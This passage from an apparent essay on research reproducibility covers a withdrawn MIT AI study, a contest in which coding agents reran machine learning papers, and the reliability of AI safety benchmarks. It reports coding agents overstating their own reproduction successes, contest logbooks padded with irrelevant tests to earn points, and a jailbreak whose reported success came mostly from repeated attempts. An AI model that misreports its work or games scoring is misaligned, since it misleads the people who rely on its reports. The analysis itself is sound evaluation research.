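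Ryan's use of the paper would not have been justified even if the spreadsheet had contained no errors. Recessions cut tax revenue and push up public spending, so slow growth can cause high debt as well as result from it. This is a problem of validity, and reproducing the figure would not have exposed it. Rogoff says the 2010 paper did not claim that debt caused slow growth.

### Checking the workshop paper's version

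Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe this case inaccurately. They omit the 90% threshold and quote a sentence saying that growth falls by about two percentage points when "external debt" reaches 60% of GDP. In the original, that sentence is about emerging markets, and external debt includes what private companies owe abroad. Reinhart and Rogoff wrote that they could not calculate such a threshold for advanced countries because the data went back only to 2000. Herndon and colleagues did not re-examine the emerging-market results, so their critique does not refute the quoted sentence.

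The workshop paper then reports an argument that eurozone governments used this evidence to support a 2012 treaty limiting public debt to 60% of GDP. That limit dates from the 1992 Maastricht Treaty, and Reinhart and Rogoff mention "the Maastricht criteria of 60 percent" in their paper. Their paper cannot have been the source of the limit, though politicians may have cited the paper to defend it.

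The most serious charge against "Growth in a Time of Debt" is that it contributed to austerity in Britain, which the workshop paper links to hundreds of thousands of excess deaths. Blaming the economists for some of those deaths would require showing that the government would have cut less without their research. Herndon and colleagues show that the paper was prominent, counting more than 500 academic results and 76 major media features, and they call its influence on the case for austerity indisputable. But politicians who already wanted to cut spending had good reason to cite a paper that seemed to support them. Rogoff adds that the word "austerity" does not appear in the paper and that he and Reinhart had publicly argued for writing down some countries' debts. The paper clearly gave austerity's supporters a better argument, but how much it changed spending is unknown.

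### Two AI papers that MIT withdrew its support from

AI research has had similar failures, though with much smaller known consequences. In late 2024, an MIT economics student posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), which reported that a large US company had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 of its materials scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, with the best researchers almost doubling their output and the bottom third gaining little.

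The paper reached policymakers within months, before any journal had published it. On 27 March 2025, it appeared as one of three examples in the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. Five days later, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, cited it in her speech *The transformative power of AI* (2025) as evidence that AI helps high performers most in complex work such as scientific research. She then warned that AI would probably increase inequality in the labour market.

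By then MIT had been looking into the paper for almost two months. It began a confidential review in early February, after two of its best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, raised concerns about the paper, which had thanked them in a footnote. On 16 May MIT published its conclusion in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025). The university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked the website that hosted the preprint to mark it as withdrawn. Citing student privacy, MIT did not explain what was wrong with the data.

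The Congressional Research Service dropped the study in a revised briefing dated the same day and added a note explaining why. The first version said that AI tools had helped less experienced workers most in two studies and the most productive workers most in a third. The revised version kept only the first pattern. In July 2026, the European Central Bank's online copy of Lagarde's speech still cited the paper in a footnote, with no correction. Lagarde also cited studies of entrepreneurs and investors, so her point did not depend on this paper alone.

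Publishing the data and code might not have prevented this, because another team running the same analysis on the same data might well have got 44% again. The doubt was about where the data came from, which an outsider could hardly have settled without the company's help. A confidential review also leaves policymakers at risk of relying on a doubtful paper while it is under way. MIT had good reasons to keep its review private, but others were still presenting the paper as sound evidence during the more than three months MIT spent investigating it.

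The second paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), came from a cybersecurity research group at MIT's business school. It claimed in April that AI was behind about 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. A speaker repeated the figure at the group's conference, according to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *MIT CAMS AI Cybersecurity Conference Meeting Summary*.

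In October, security researchers read the paper closely and ridiculed it. The paper cited advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, as evidence, but Gooding (2025) notes that none of them mentions AI (*Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, on the security company Socket's blog). MIT took the paper offline by the end of the month and announced that a revised version was on its way (Techzine, *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*).

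There is no clear sign that any government relied on the 80% figure, so this is at most a case where a failed result nearly shaped policy. The figure would have appealed to anyone seeking a bigger security budget or tighter controls on AI models, and to a company selling protection. Criminals may well have been using AI at the time, but the paper could not show how often. Anyone could have discovered this weakness in the evidence by opening the documents the paper cited, without repeating any of the analysis.

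### From cases to rates

None of these three failures was found through a replication. Herndon and colleagues needed the original spreadsheet, MIT acted on concerns from people close to the research, and the ransomware paper's critics read its sources. This is a reason for regulators to do the cheap checks first, since a new experiment would have been the slowest and most expensive way to find any of these problems.

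These cases show how a faulty result can reach policymakers. Each paper had a memorable number from researchers at a prestigious university, and others repeated it before anyone had checked the evidence. But the cases can't show how often this happens. People know about the error in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet because the paper was famous enough to attract critics, who were able to get the file. Errors in an obscure consultant's report may never be found, but people also rarely write case histories of sound studies that led to sensible rules.

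To estimate how often findings fail, researchers have to choose a set of studies before they know the results and then try to repeat them all. In psychology, the Open Science Collaboration did this with 100 studies from three leading journals and published the results in 2015. Its teams ran new experiments, using the original materials where they could. 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repetitions found one in the same direction, and the effects were on average about half as large. Teams chose studies from a restricted list according to their interests and expertise, not at random as Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams state. The 36% is therefore not a precise estimate even for those three journals, and it does not mean that the other findings were all false.

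A similar project in cancer biology, which ended in 2021, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. It completed 50, from 23 papers. These are the experiments that the project finished, whether or not the results matched, though the workshop paper describes them as "successfully reproduced". For effects that the original papers had reported as positive, the median effect size was 85% smaller in the repetitions. Of the effects that the team could assess using several statistical criteria together, 46% held up.

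The 143 experiments that the team never finished matter as much as the ones that failed. None of the original papers described its methods fully enough for another laboratory to repeat an experiment without asking the authors for help, and in about a third of cases the authors gave none or did not reply. The original data were openly available for only 2% of the experiments. The project showed that those 143 results would be hard to check, but not whether they were true.

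In 2025, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a network of laboratories that repeated biomedical experiments from Brazilian papers, reported success rates of between 15% and 45%, depending on the criterion. Economists have had trouble even reproducing results using the original data, which should be easier than repeating an experiment. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams report that, in a 2006 study of a journal that required authors to share their data, researchers could reproduce the results of only 14 of 62 papers.

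These rates are for particular journals and fields, and they are weak evidence about harm. The workshop paper suggests that unreliable laboratory findings put cancer patients into futile trials, and notes that 19 out of 20 cancer drugs that enter clinical trials never get a licence. Unreliable findings plausibly explain some of these failures, but drugs also fail because they are unsafe or unprofitable, and even a reliable result in mice may not carry over to people.

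The equivalent for AI policy would be to try to reproduce a sample of the studies that governments cite. The 921 preprints that Tran and colleagues found in public comments on US rules would be a reasonable place to start. For each study that failed, researchers would then ask whether the government would have decided differently without it. Both steps would be needed to show how much bad policy comes from bad research.

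### Transparency rules at the Environmental Protection Agency

Requiring checkable evidence can also do harm if officials use the requirement to set aside sound evidence. In January 2021, in the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on the science behind its major regulations. The agency would have had to give more weight to studies of how different doses of a pollutant or chemical affect people and the environment if their underlying data were available for independent validation than if the data had to stay private.

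The agency's leaders said that people subject to expensive regulations should be able to check the science behind them. This principle is fair, and the history of *Growth in a Time of Debt* supports it. But many of the most important pollution studies rely on medical records that researchers have promised to keep confidential. For older studies, researchers may no longer be able to ask participants for permission, or even to find all the data.

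The best-known example is the Six Cities study, in which Harvard researchers followed more than 8,000 adults and found higher death rates in cities with more fine-particle pollution. The study, published in 1993, helped justify strict limits on such pollution, and industry groups demanded the data. The researchers refused to publish the data but shared them with a separate team organised by the Health Effects Institute, a research body funded jointly by the EPA and carmakers. In 2000, that team reported that it had largely confirmed the original findings, so outsiders were able to reproduce the study without the data being made public.

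The EPA's rule lasted less than a month. Environmental groups sued, and a federal judge in Montana found that the agency had wrongly classed the rule as procedural, which would have allowed it to take effect immediately. On 1 February 2021, the judge vacated the rule at the request of the EPA, by then under President Biden. The court did not decide whether discounting studies with private data was good science, so the ruling doesn't prevent another agency from trying a similar rule with a stronger legal basis.

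### The Gold Standard Science order

In May 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which applies to federal agencies generally. It lists nine qualities that science should have, beginning with reproducibility. Others include transparency, openness about error and uncertainty, and treating negative results as useful. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential scientific information where the law allows. A senior appointee at each agency handles alleged violations and can order corrections.

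Much of this resembles what reformers have asked for for years, and the point about negative results matches one of the three remedies that Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams propose for AI research. The White House argued that public trust in science had fallen and that many researchers believed there was a reproducibility crisis. It also complained that agencies had presented worst-case scenarios as likely ones, such as in climate projections.

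Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order. Critics' main concern is who decides whether a study is reproducible enough, and few object to reproducibility itself. A political appointee who dislikes a finding could declare that it falls short, since no study meets all nine standards perfectly. Some evidence also comes from events that nobody can or should repeat, such as an oil spill or an accidental poisoning. The White House's science office issued guidance in June 2025, and agencies began publishing plans to implement the order that summer. A later president could revoke the executive order without going to Congress.

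Both measures are dangerous mainly because of how they treat studies that outsiders can't check. Under the EPA's rule, such a study would automatically have counted for less. A similar rule for AI would tend to favour developers. Suppose a hospital finds in its patient records that an AI system misses certain cancers, while the developer has a reassuring score on a public benchmark. Anyone can download the benchmark, but the hospital can't publish its records. The regulator would have to give less weight to the evidence from real patients, even if the benchmark were a poor measure of how the system performs in hospitals. The developer could also replace the model with a new version, and then nobody could repeat the hospital's study.

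A regulator could instead respond to a lack of public data by arranging a private check, as the Health Effects Institute did for the Six Cities study. An independent team would examine the hospital's records under a confidentiality agreement and publish its conclusions. The regulator would also have to apply the same standard to the developer's safety claims, and give less weight to evidence from any party that refused access without a good reason. Refusing all access would then no longer benefit whoever held the data, though the regulator would still have to decide how to treat evidence that nobody can check in time.

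## Large-scale attempts to rerun machine learning papers

In the summer of 2026, volunteers tested claims from 2,226 machine learning papers in 19 days using coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. By comparison, the reproducibility track at NeurIPS accepted 16 papers that year. Agents have made it practical to check thousands of public papers, and they have found real errors. But many of the failed reproductions they report don't show that a paper is wrong.

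### The ICML contest

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, organised the project with AlphaXiv, a website about research papers. They ran it as a contest, described in Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Participants chose a paper accepted at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), set a coding agent to work on it and published a logbook of the experiments, including any failures and shortcuts. An automated judge then gave a verdict on each claim.

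The 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks and examined 35,908 claims, according to Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. Some papers fall into more than one row of the results:

| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Independent teams got conflicting results | 242 (11%) |

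Many other cases were inconclusive because artefacts were missing or the test was too small. The percentages apply only to papers that participants chose to test. The contest rewarded volume, so participants had good reason to pick papers whose experiments needed few resources. Results for the conference's other papers might be better or worse.

The organisers also used "reproduction" more loosely than ACM does. If a paper came without code, the agent had to rebuild the experiment itself. Participants could also claim a full reproduction after replacing a closed model with a similar open one, as long as the closed model was not the paper's own contribution. ACM would call both replications. Swapping models is reasonable when a paper is about a general method, but it can't confirm a claim about a particular product, such as a developer's claim that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts.

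### Two points for a verdict

Under Hugging Face's (2026) scoring rules, participants earned two points for either fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim. A "toy" test, on a much smaller scale than the original, earned one point, and an inconclusive result earned nothing. Participants therefore had no reason to favour confirming a claim over refuting it, but they did have a reason to reach a verdict even when they couldn't tell whether the claim held.

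The two highest scorers submitted 715 logbooks between them, or about 19 a day each. According to figures a reader compiled in a comment on a post by the runner-up, ProCreations, the pair obtained a full verdict on about 98% of the claims they tested. ProCreations falsified 267 claims, but other participants' agents had verified 142 of those claims, worded identically. Across the whole contest, the reader found 405 claims that the judge had marked as both verified and falsified.

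One of these was a mathematical result that was supposed to hold for parameter values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested 2/3 in 60 settings and found that the result failed. Another participant tested four values no higher than 0.5 and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its own conclusion. The reader pointed out that such a verdict applies only to the logbook, not to the paper.

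The judge was a single language model, GLM-5.2. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers told the judge not to trust the agents' assessments of their own work, and rechecked claimed falsifications themselves. These precautions were necessary because some of the tests had little to do with the paper being tested. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena tested a paper about detecting deception in language models by giving a different model five maths problems, and estimated that this was worth two points.

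In another logbook, *Falsification logbook*, ProCreations declared all six claims of a paper false after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's own tables and figures, without running a model. One claim was that a score fell by 45%, but the paper's data gave 35%. The authors should correct a slip like that, but it does not mean their experiment was faulty.

The contest also turned up more serious errors. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a paper whose code used a different training objective from its theory, and scores distorted by padding, the filler that makes inputs the same length. Some experiments were too short to reveal counterexamples that appeared later. Authors confirmed several findings and began to correct their papers.

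But reviewers disproved some of the claimed falsifications. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) report in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* that the organisers had to withdraw one after discovering that the reproduction compared running times in different units.

### "Failed to run" and "false" are different verdicts

Dong and colleagues built a more cautious process for STAI-X 2026, a small conference that would not publish a paper in its proceedings until reviewers had closed every problem they raised. For each figure and table of experimental results, authors filled in a checklist listing the script to run, the output to expect, how long the script would take and which parts nobody could reproduce. An agent then had 30 minutes to check each item. A second agent reviewed the evidence and decided whether the authors needed to do anything, and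 human reviewers approved every request before it went to the authors.

The agents checked 133 figures and tables from 36 papers. They obtained fresh results for 48 and failed for the other 85. In 68 of those failures, they concluded that the authors had nothing to fix. The most common obstacle was that the full experiment needed more time or computing power than the conference could provide. In other cases, the authors had said in advance that some data were private. The remaining 17 failures needed a response from the authors, as did three of the successful runs, because the output was incomplete or did not match the paper.

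The process therefore distinguishes three things that a single "failed" label would combine: whether the code ran, whether its output agreed with the paper, and whether the authors had to repair or explain something. A regulator could apply the same distinctions to the 94% refusal claim. If the developer's scorer crashes on the regulator's computers, the regulator learns almost nothing about the model. If the scorer runs and the model refuses only 71% of prompts, the regulator has evidence against the claim. If a key file is missing, the developer should supply it, but the claim could still be true.

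A crash is only weak evidence against a finding. If a finding is 60% likely to be true, and code fails to run for 60% of true findings and 70% of false ones, a crash lowers the probability that it is true only to 56%, compared with about 24% after the well-powered but failed replication in the earlier example.

Reviewers raised 20 issues about ten papers with their authors. Missing code accounted for 14 of the issues, nine of them in a single paper. All ten teams updated their code, and reviewers eventually closed every issue, but closing an issue didn't always mean that the result had been reproduced. In six cases, the agent recommended closure after confirming that the authors had supplied the missing code, although it could not run the full experiment. In another, a reviewer found that the calculation reported as missing was already elsewhere in the authors' files.

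The agents were also inconsistent. When Dong and colleagues repeated the audit three times on 39 figures and tables from these ten papers, the agents flagged 22, 25 and 21 of them for the authors to act on. With blank checklists, the counts rose to 28, 29 and 27. This suggests that the authors' explanations prevented some needless requests.

But those explanations could also steer an agent away from a real fault. One checklist said to assemble a table from saved results, and all three agents that saw this instruction did so without rerunning the experiment. An agent with a blank checklist traced the numbers back to the code that generated the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper. An examiner who checks a developer's safety tests will need the developer's guidance to get started, but should also look at some of the work without it.

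### What goes into a failure rate

Another project checked papers from the same ICML and got much worse results. SAI, a research-review company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, used agents to examine all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation, fewer than 1% of submissions. The agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives this as eight out of 105 completed reproductions, while 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), another Chinese report, gives it as eight out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims.

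Either way, the rate is below 10%, while 51% of the papers in the Hugging Face contest had at least one verified claim. Much of the gap comes from how success is defined, since verifying one claim is far easier than verifying 80% of them. A newspaper could accurately report either that half of the conference's tested papers held up or that over 90% of its best ones did not.

SAI's failures also had very different causes. 程 mentions missing files, broken software dependencies and results that did not match the paper. 程 also warns that failing to reproduce a result is very different from discovering fraud. A mismatch is evidence against a claim, while a missing file mostly shows that the authors were careless about sharing. Some mismatches were serious. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the figure was 6.31% in the released version.

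Agents can also look for faults by reading code and comparing it with the paper. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues did this for 100 randomly chosen experimental papers in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Code was available for 87 of them, and the agent reported 609 discrepancies. For only 8% of papers did it find the code behind every result it traced. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the discrepancies and judged 1.7% incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial. The agent's reports were therefore mostly accurate, but they were largely about incomplete code and descriptions that didn't match the code.

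The same is true in economics, where journals often require authors to publish their data and code. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, used a language model to rerun the materials for 4,452 articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%). A discrepancy could be anywhere in an article or its appendix, and could be as serious as the error in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet or as minor as a wrong digit in a footnote.

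A regulator that commissions a mass check of papers should ask for separate counts of results that matched, disagreed or could not be tested. Before a disagreement counts against a paper, a person should confirm it and give the authors a chance to reply.

### When the agent is at fault

An agent can also fail because it lacks the skill to reproduce a paper. Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM, a benchmark of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, to measure that skill. For each paper, they chose one result in advance, usually from the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the main claim, and decided how close an agent had to get to it. They gave the agent ample computing time. A separate language model then graded the logs and outputs, not the agent's own account of its performance. Its grades agreed fairly well with human graders'.

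Four agents attempted each paper once, and their success depended heavily on what the authors had released. The middle column below comes from an automated survey of 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The remaining 10% of those papers had inaccessible materials or no experiments.

| What the authors released | Share of papers surveyed | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 33% | 41% |
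| Code and data, but no trained model | 44% | 27% |
| No code | 13% | 15% |

The top row is the most informative about the agents, because Salunkhe and colleagues had confirmed that the necessary materials for these papers were available. Every agent still failed on most of them. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so most agents stopped early.

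In another 76 attempts, the agent ran the experiment faithfully but its result fell outside the permitted range. These cases are the most likely to reveal a problem with a paper. But no human had repeated the experiments on the same computers, so Salunkhe and colleagues could not distinguish the agents' mistakes from chance or differences in hardware.

People have done better than agents, at least on older papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite Edward Raff, who tried to rebuild published methods without the authors' code and succeeded for 162 of 255 papers (64%). The best agent managed 15% under similar conditions. The papers were different and Raff had no fixed computing allowance, but the gap suggests that many of the agents' failures were due to the agents rather than the papers.

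The agents' reports of their own success were also unreliable. They reported reproducing the result in 128 attempts, but the grader confirmed only 73 successes in total. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes but had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent, reported 19 but had 27. A regulator therefore can't rely on an agent's closing summary, and also needs the logs and an independent person or system to read them.

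These success rates will probably soon be out of date. The 24% replication rate that Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite comes from PaperBench (2025), which tested agents on only 20 papers, using rubrics that the papers' authors had helped to write. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, has since trained a fairly small model, Faraday, specifically to replicate papers. It outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers held back from its training. RECLAIM left out models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of their cost, so 41% is not the best that agents could do in 2026.

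Another way to judge agents is to compare them with people who have tried to use the same code. On GitHub, users can post an "issue" to report that a file is missing or a script gives the wrong answer. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) used these reports as evidence of what blocks reproduction in practice, and built a test from 1,149 recent machine learning cases. This avoids the expense of having experts examine every paper. However, people only report problems with code they have tried to use, so a paper with no reported problems may be one whose code nobody has tried.

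### What regulators can now afford to check

RECLAIM's attempts cost an average of $12 each, or $66 for each confirmed reproduction. If the 921 preprints that Tran and colleagues found in public comments were all papers of this kind, one attempt at one result from each would cost about $11,000, plus the time people spent reviewing the failures. A government could easily afford this, and the attempts would show which studies deserved a closer look.

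Automated checking of the research that governments use to judge their own policies is also becoming cheaper and more reliable. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well language models find errors in policy evaluations. Early reasoning models found about 30% of errors. Eighteen months later, one model found 99% in the part of the test with a single error to catch. The lowest price of finding half of the errors fell about ninetyfold in a year. The 99% figure does not measure false alarms, and a tool that also flags sound work can waste a lot of time even if it catches every error.

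Reproducing a whole paper costs far more than testing one result. The median cost of a full reproduction in SAI's audit was about $8,900, according to 机器之心, and 17 papers would have cost more than $100,000 each. At the median price, checking all 921 preprints would cost over $8 million. A regulator would do better to test one central result from each paper and save full reproductions for the few studies that a decision depends on.

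More money would not have been enough to reproduce the largest experiments in RECLAIM. Even these were small, because RECLAIM only included results that needed at most about 96 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which is a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a frontier model. The agents succeeded in only one of 48 attempts at the largest experiments and used just 6% of the available computing time. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that these papers are also more complicated, since they more often require a full training run.

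Outsiders can't rerun other results because they depend on a model that outsiders don't control. RECLAIM excluded papers that needed paid or closed models. Four of the papers in SAI's audit relied on models that had since gone offline, and 程 notes that nobody can ever repeat those experiments. A developer's safety claim about its own closed model has the same weakness, and better agents would not remove it. A regulator that expects to retest a model has to secure access to that exact version while it still exists.

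## Experiments that change how a benchmark is run and see whether the score holds

A regulator with access to a model can test it repeatedly, but the score will depend partly on how it runs the test. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used five published scorers to grade the same answers from 13 language models to one set of prompts. One scorer marked 97% of the answers as unsafe and another marked about 12%. Experiments like this change one part of a test at a time to find out how much of a score reflects the model and how much the test.

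### Where variation enters a score

Five parts of a test can change the result, and adding more prompts helps with only the first two.

| Part of the test | Why the score can change | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | The prompts are a sample of what users might ask, and another sample could be easier or harder | More prompts |
| Random generation | A model can answer the same prompt safely once and unsafely the next time | More prompts, or several answers to each |
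| Hardware and software | Chips and programs round numbers differently, which can tip a model towards another word, and hosting services use different settings | Recording the setup and testing the service that people use |
| Wording and format | A model may choose the right option from a list but not produce it unprompted, or the reverse | Testing several versions of each question |
| Scorer and rubric | Scorers make mistakes and count different things as unsafe | Comparing the scorer with human judgments |

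The service that hosts a model can affect its benchmark score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro through three services. The scoring program failed to find an answer in 3.0% of the model's multiple-choice replies from one service, which capped their length, and in 0.6% of those from the other two, both run by Google. The main analysis counted these replies as unsafe. Gringras also had to discard 2,000 replies because they came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

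### Sampling error and a 5% limit

Most published test results had no margin of error when Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied standard statistics to language model tests. Miller treats a benchmark's prompts as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible prompts. If a model answers a share p of n prompts unsafely, the standard error of that share is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

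The range within 1.96 standard errors of p is a 95% confidence interval, which means it will contain the true share for the whole pool in about 95% of tests.

Suppose a rule bars any model that gives unsafe answers to more than 5% of prompts. One laboratory finds 8 unsafe answers in 200 (4%) and would pass the model, while another finds 12 in 200 (6%) and would fail it. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1.3% to 6.7% for the first laboratory and 2.7% to 9.3% for the second. Both include 5%, so neither laboratory has shown whether the model exceeds the limit.

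The two laboratories' results are consistent with each other. The results are independent and differ by two points, which is less than the standard error of the difference, √(1.4² + 1.7²), or about 2.2 points. If the true rate were the same in both tests, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

A laboratory would need about 1,500 prompts (1.96² × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 0.01²) to measure a rate of 4% with a margin of error of one percentage point either way. Halving that margin would take four times as many. Two laboratories using different prompts would each need about 1,900 to have an 80% chance of telling a 4% rate from a 6% rate. Comparing two models on the same questions takes fewer, because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for the other. Miller calculates that, on reasonable assumptions, about 1,000 questions are enough to detect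 a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time.

Risky models can also pass small tests by chance. A model with a true rate of unsafe answers of 7% has about a one-in-six chance of passing a 200-prompt test that allows up to ten unsafe answers. If a developer runs five such tests with fresh prompts and publishes only the best result, the chance of reporting a pass rises to about 60%.

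These calculations assume that the prompts are unrelated. Many benchmarks contain groups of similar ones, such as the same request in several phrasings. Miller gives a corrected standard error for this case:

√(SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the uncorrected standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two prompts, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every pair of different prompts in the same group, counted in both orders. When a model tends to do equally well on related prompts, most of the products in the sum are positive, and the corrected standard error is larger than SE.

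Suppose the first laboratory's 200 prompts are 50 requests, each phrased in four ways, and the phrasing never affects the result. The laboratory then has only 50 independent results, so its standard error doubles from 1.4 to 2.8 points. In real test data, Miller found that correcting for related questions tripled the standard error for a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it for a maths test that repeated each question in several languages.

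### Random answers and repeated attempts

Part of the sampling error comes from randomness in the model's answers. A laboratory can reduce this part by collecting several answers to each question and averaging their scores, but the error from differences between questions will remain. In one of Miller's examples, the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Six answers per question cut it by five ninths, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

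A tester could instead reduce noise by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so its answers hardly vary. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose alone, because it changes the behaviour under test. If a model gives an unsafe answer to some prompt 30% of the time at its normal setting, it might never do so at zero. The test would be more repeatable but would miss a failure that users regularly encounter.

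The number of attempts matters most in tests of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the trick worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these rates can't be compared because they measure different things. If a request succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in K attempts is

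1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

In a published comparison, a jailbreak that varies a model's generation settings worked for 89% of requests, while an established method worked for 31%. But the new method was scored on the most promising of 392 answers per request, and the established method on just one. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the new method on two Llama 2 models, a single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time at all settings except the highest temperatures. Most of the apparent advantage came from the number of attempts.

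They also took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and sent each one to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature, without using a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, their scorer marked at least one answer as a success. The best jailbreak in the comparison had scored 88% with a different scorer, and most of the others below 60%.

The 5% rule therefore has to specify the number of attempts. Suppose two models both give unsafe answers 4% of the time on a single attempt. The first has a 4% chance of failing on every prompt, while the second always fails on 4% of prompts and never on the rest. After ten attempts per prompt, the first will have failed at least once on about a third of prompts, but the second will have failed on the same 4%. A single-attempt rate describes what ordinary users will see, but it can badly understate how often a persistent attacker could get an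 unsafe answer.

### Five sets of prompts, five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell chose five safety benchmarks that all base their categories of harm on AI companies' usage policies, so one might expect them to give similar results. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, meaning a judge model with its instructions and its cut-off for calling an answer unsafe. They combined every set of prompts with every scorer, which produced 25 tests. They used 13 open models, which anyone can download. Four were standard chat models, three had been altered to stop them refusing, and six had extra training, in some cases for finance or medicine.

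Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that one answer, so random generation can't explain why they differed. These are the results for the prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark:

| Scorer | What it looks for | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any real answer to the question | 97.4% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
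| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Serious violations of a usage policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also gave nearly every model a very poor score on the other sets of prompts. It no longer distinguishes between models, which is a clear reason to stop using it, and the researchers left it out of their rankings.

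Changing the scorer generally mattered more than changing the prompts. Swapping scorers on the same prompts gave the unsafe rate a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points, compared with 9.9 points for swapping prompts under the same scorer. Both figures are larger than the 5% limit.

The results from JailbreakBench's scorer also varied less across the sets of prompts, by 5.6 points compared with 14.2 for StrongREJECT's. The researchers attribute this to strict, explicit criteria. That seems plausible, but a strict scorer also flags fewer answers, so its results have less room to vary.

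The rankings were most stable at the top and bottom. Gemma-2-9B, a standard chat model, was always among the three safest, and two of the models altered to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. The models in between moved much more. One finance model's position ranged across nine places out of 13, depending on the test.

The researchers then used a validity test from psychology to check whether the benchmarks measured the same kinds of harm. If two benchmarks both measure privacy harms, they should rank models similarly on privacy. Their privacy rankings should also match each other better than either matches the same benchmark's rankings on other harms. Only four of the ten categories (fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm) met this standard, all narrowly. For fraud, the average correlation was 0.84 between benchmarks and 0.81 between categories within a benchmark.

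Three categories narrowly failed, and privacy, political campaigning and hate failed badly. Privacy did worst, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.69. A developer could therefore rank well on privacy under one benchmark and poorly under another without changing its model.

The experiment used small models, and the most capable models may give answers that are easier or harder to score. Swapping scorers had a larger effect than changing prompts in only 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05, one-sided), so the researchers call that comparison suggestive. They also can't tell whether the judge model, the instructions or the cut-off caused the differences. The gap between 97% and 12% is too large for these doubts to matter much, but the claim that scorers generally matter more than prompts needs a larger study.

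### Why more prompts can't settle a disagreement between scorers

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a scorer's mistakes affect a result. On average, the measured rate is

(catch rate × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

The catch rate is the share of unsafe answers that the scorer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe answers that it flags.

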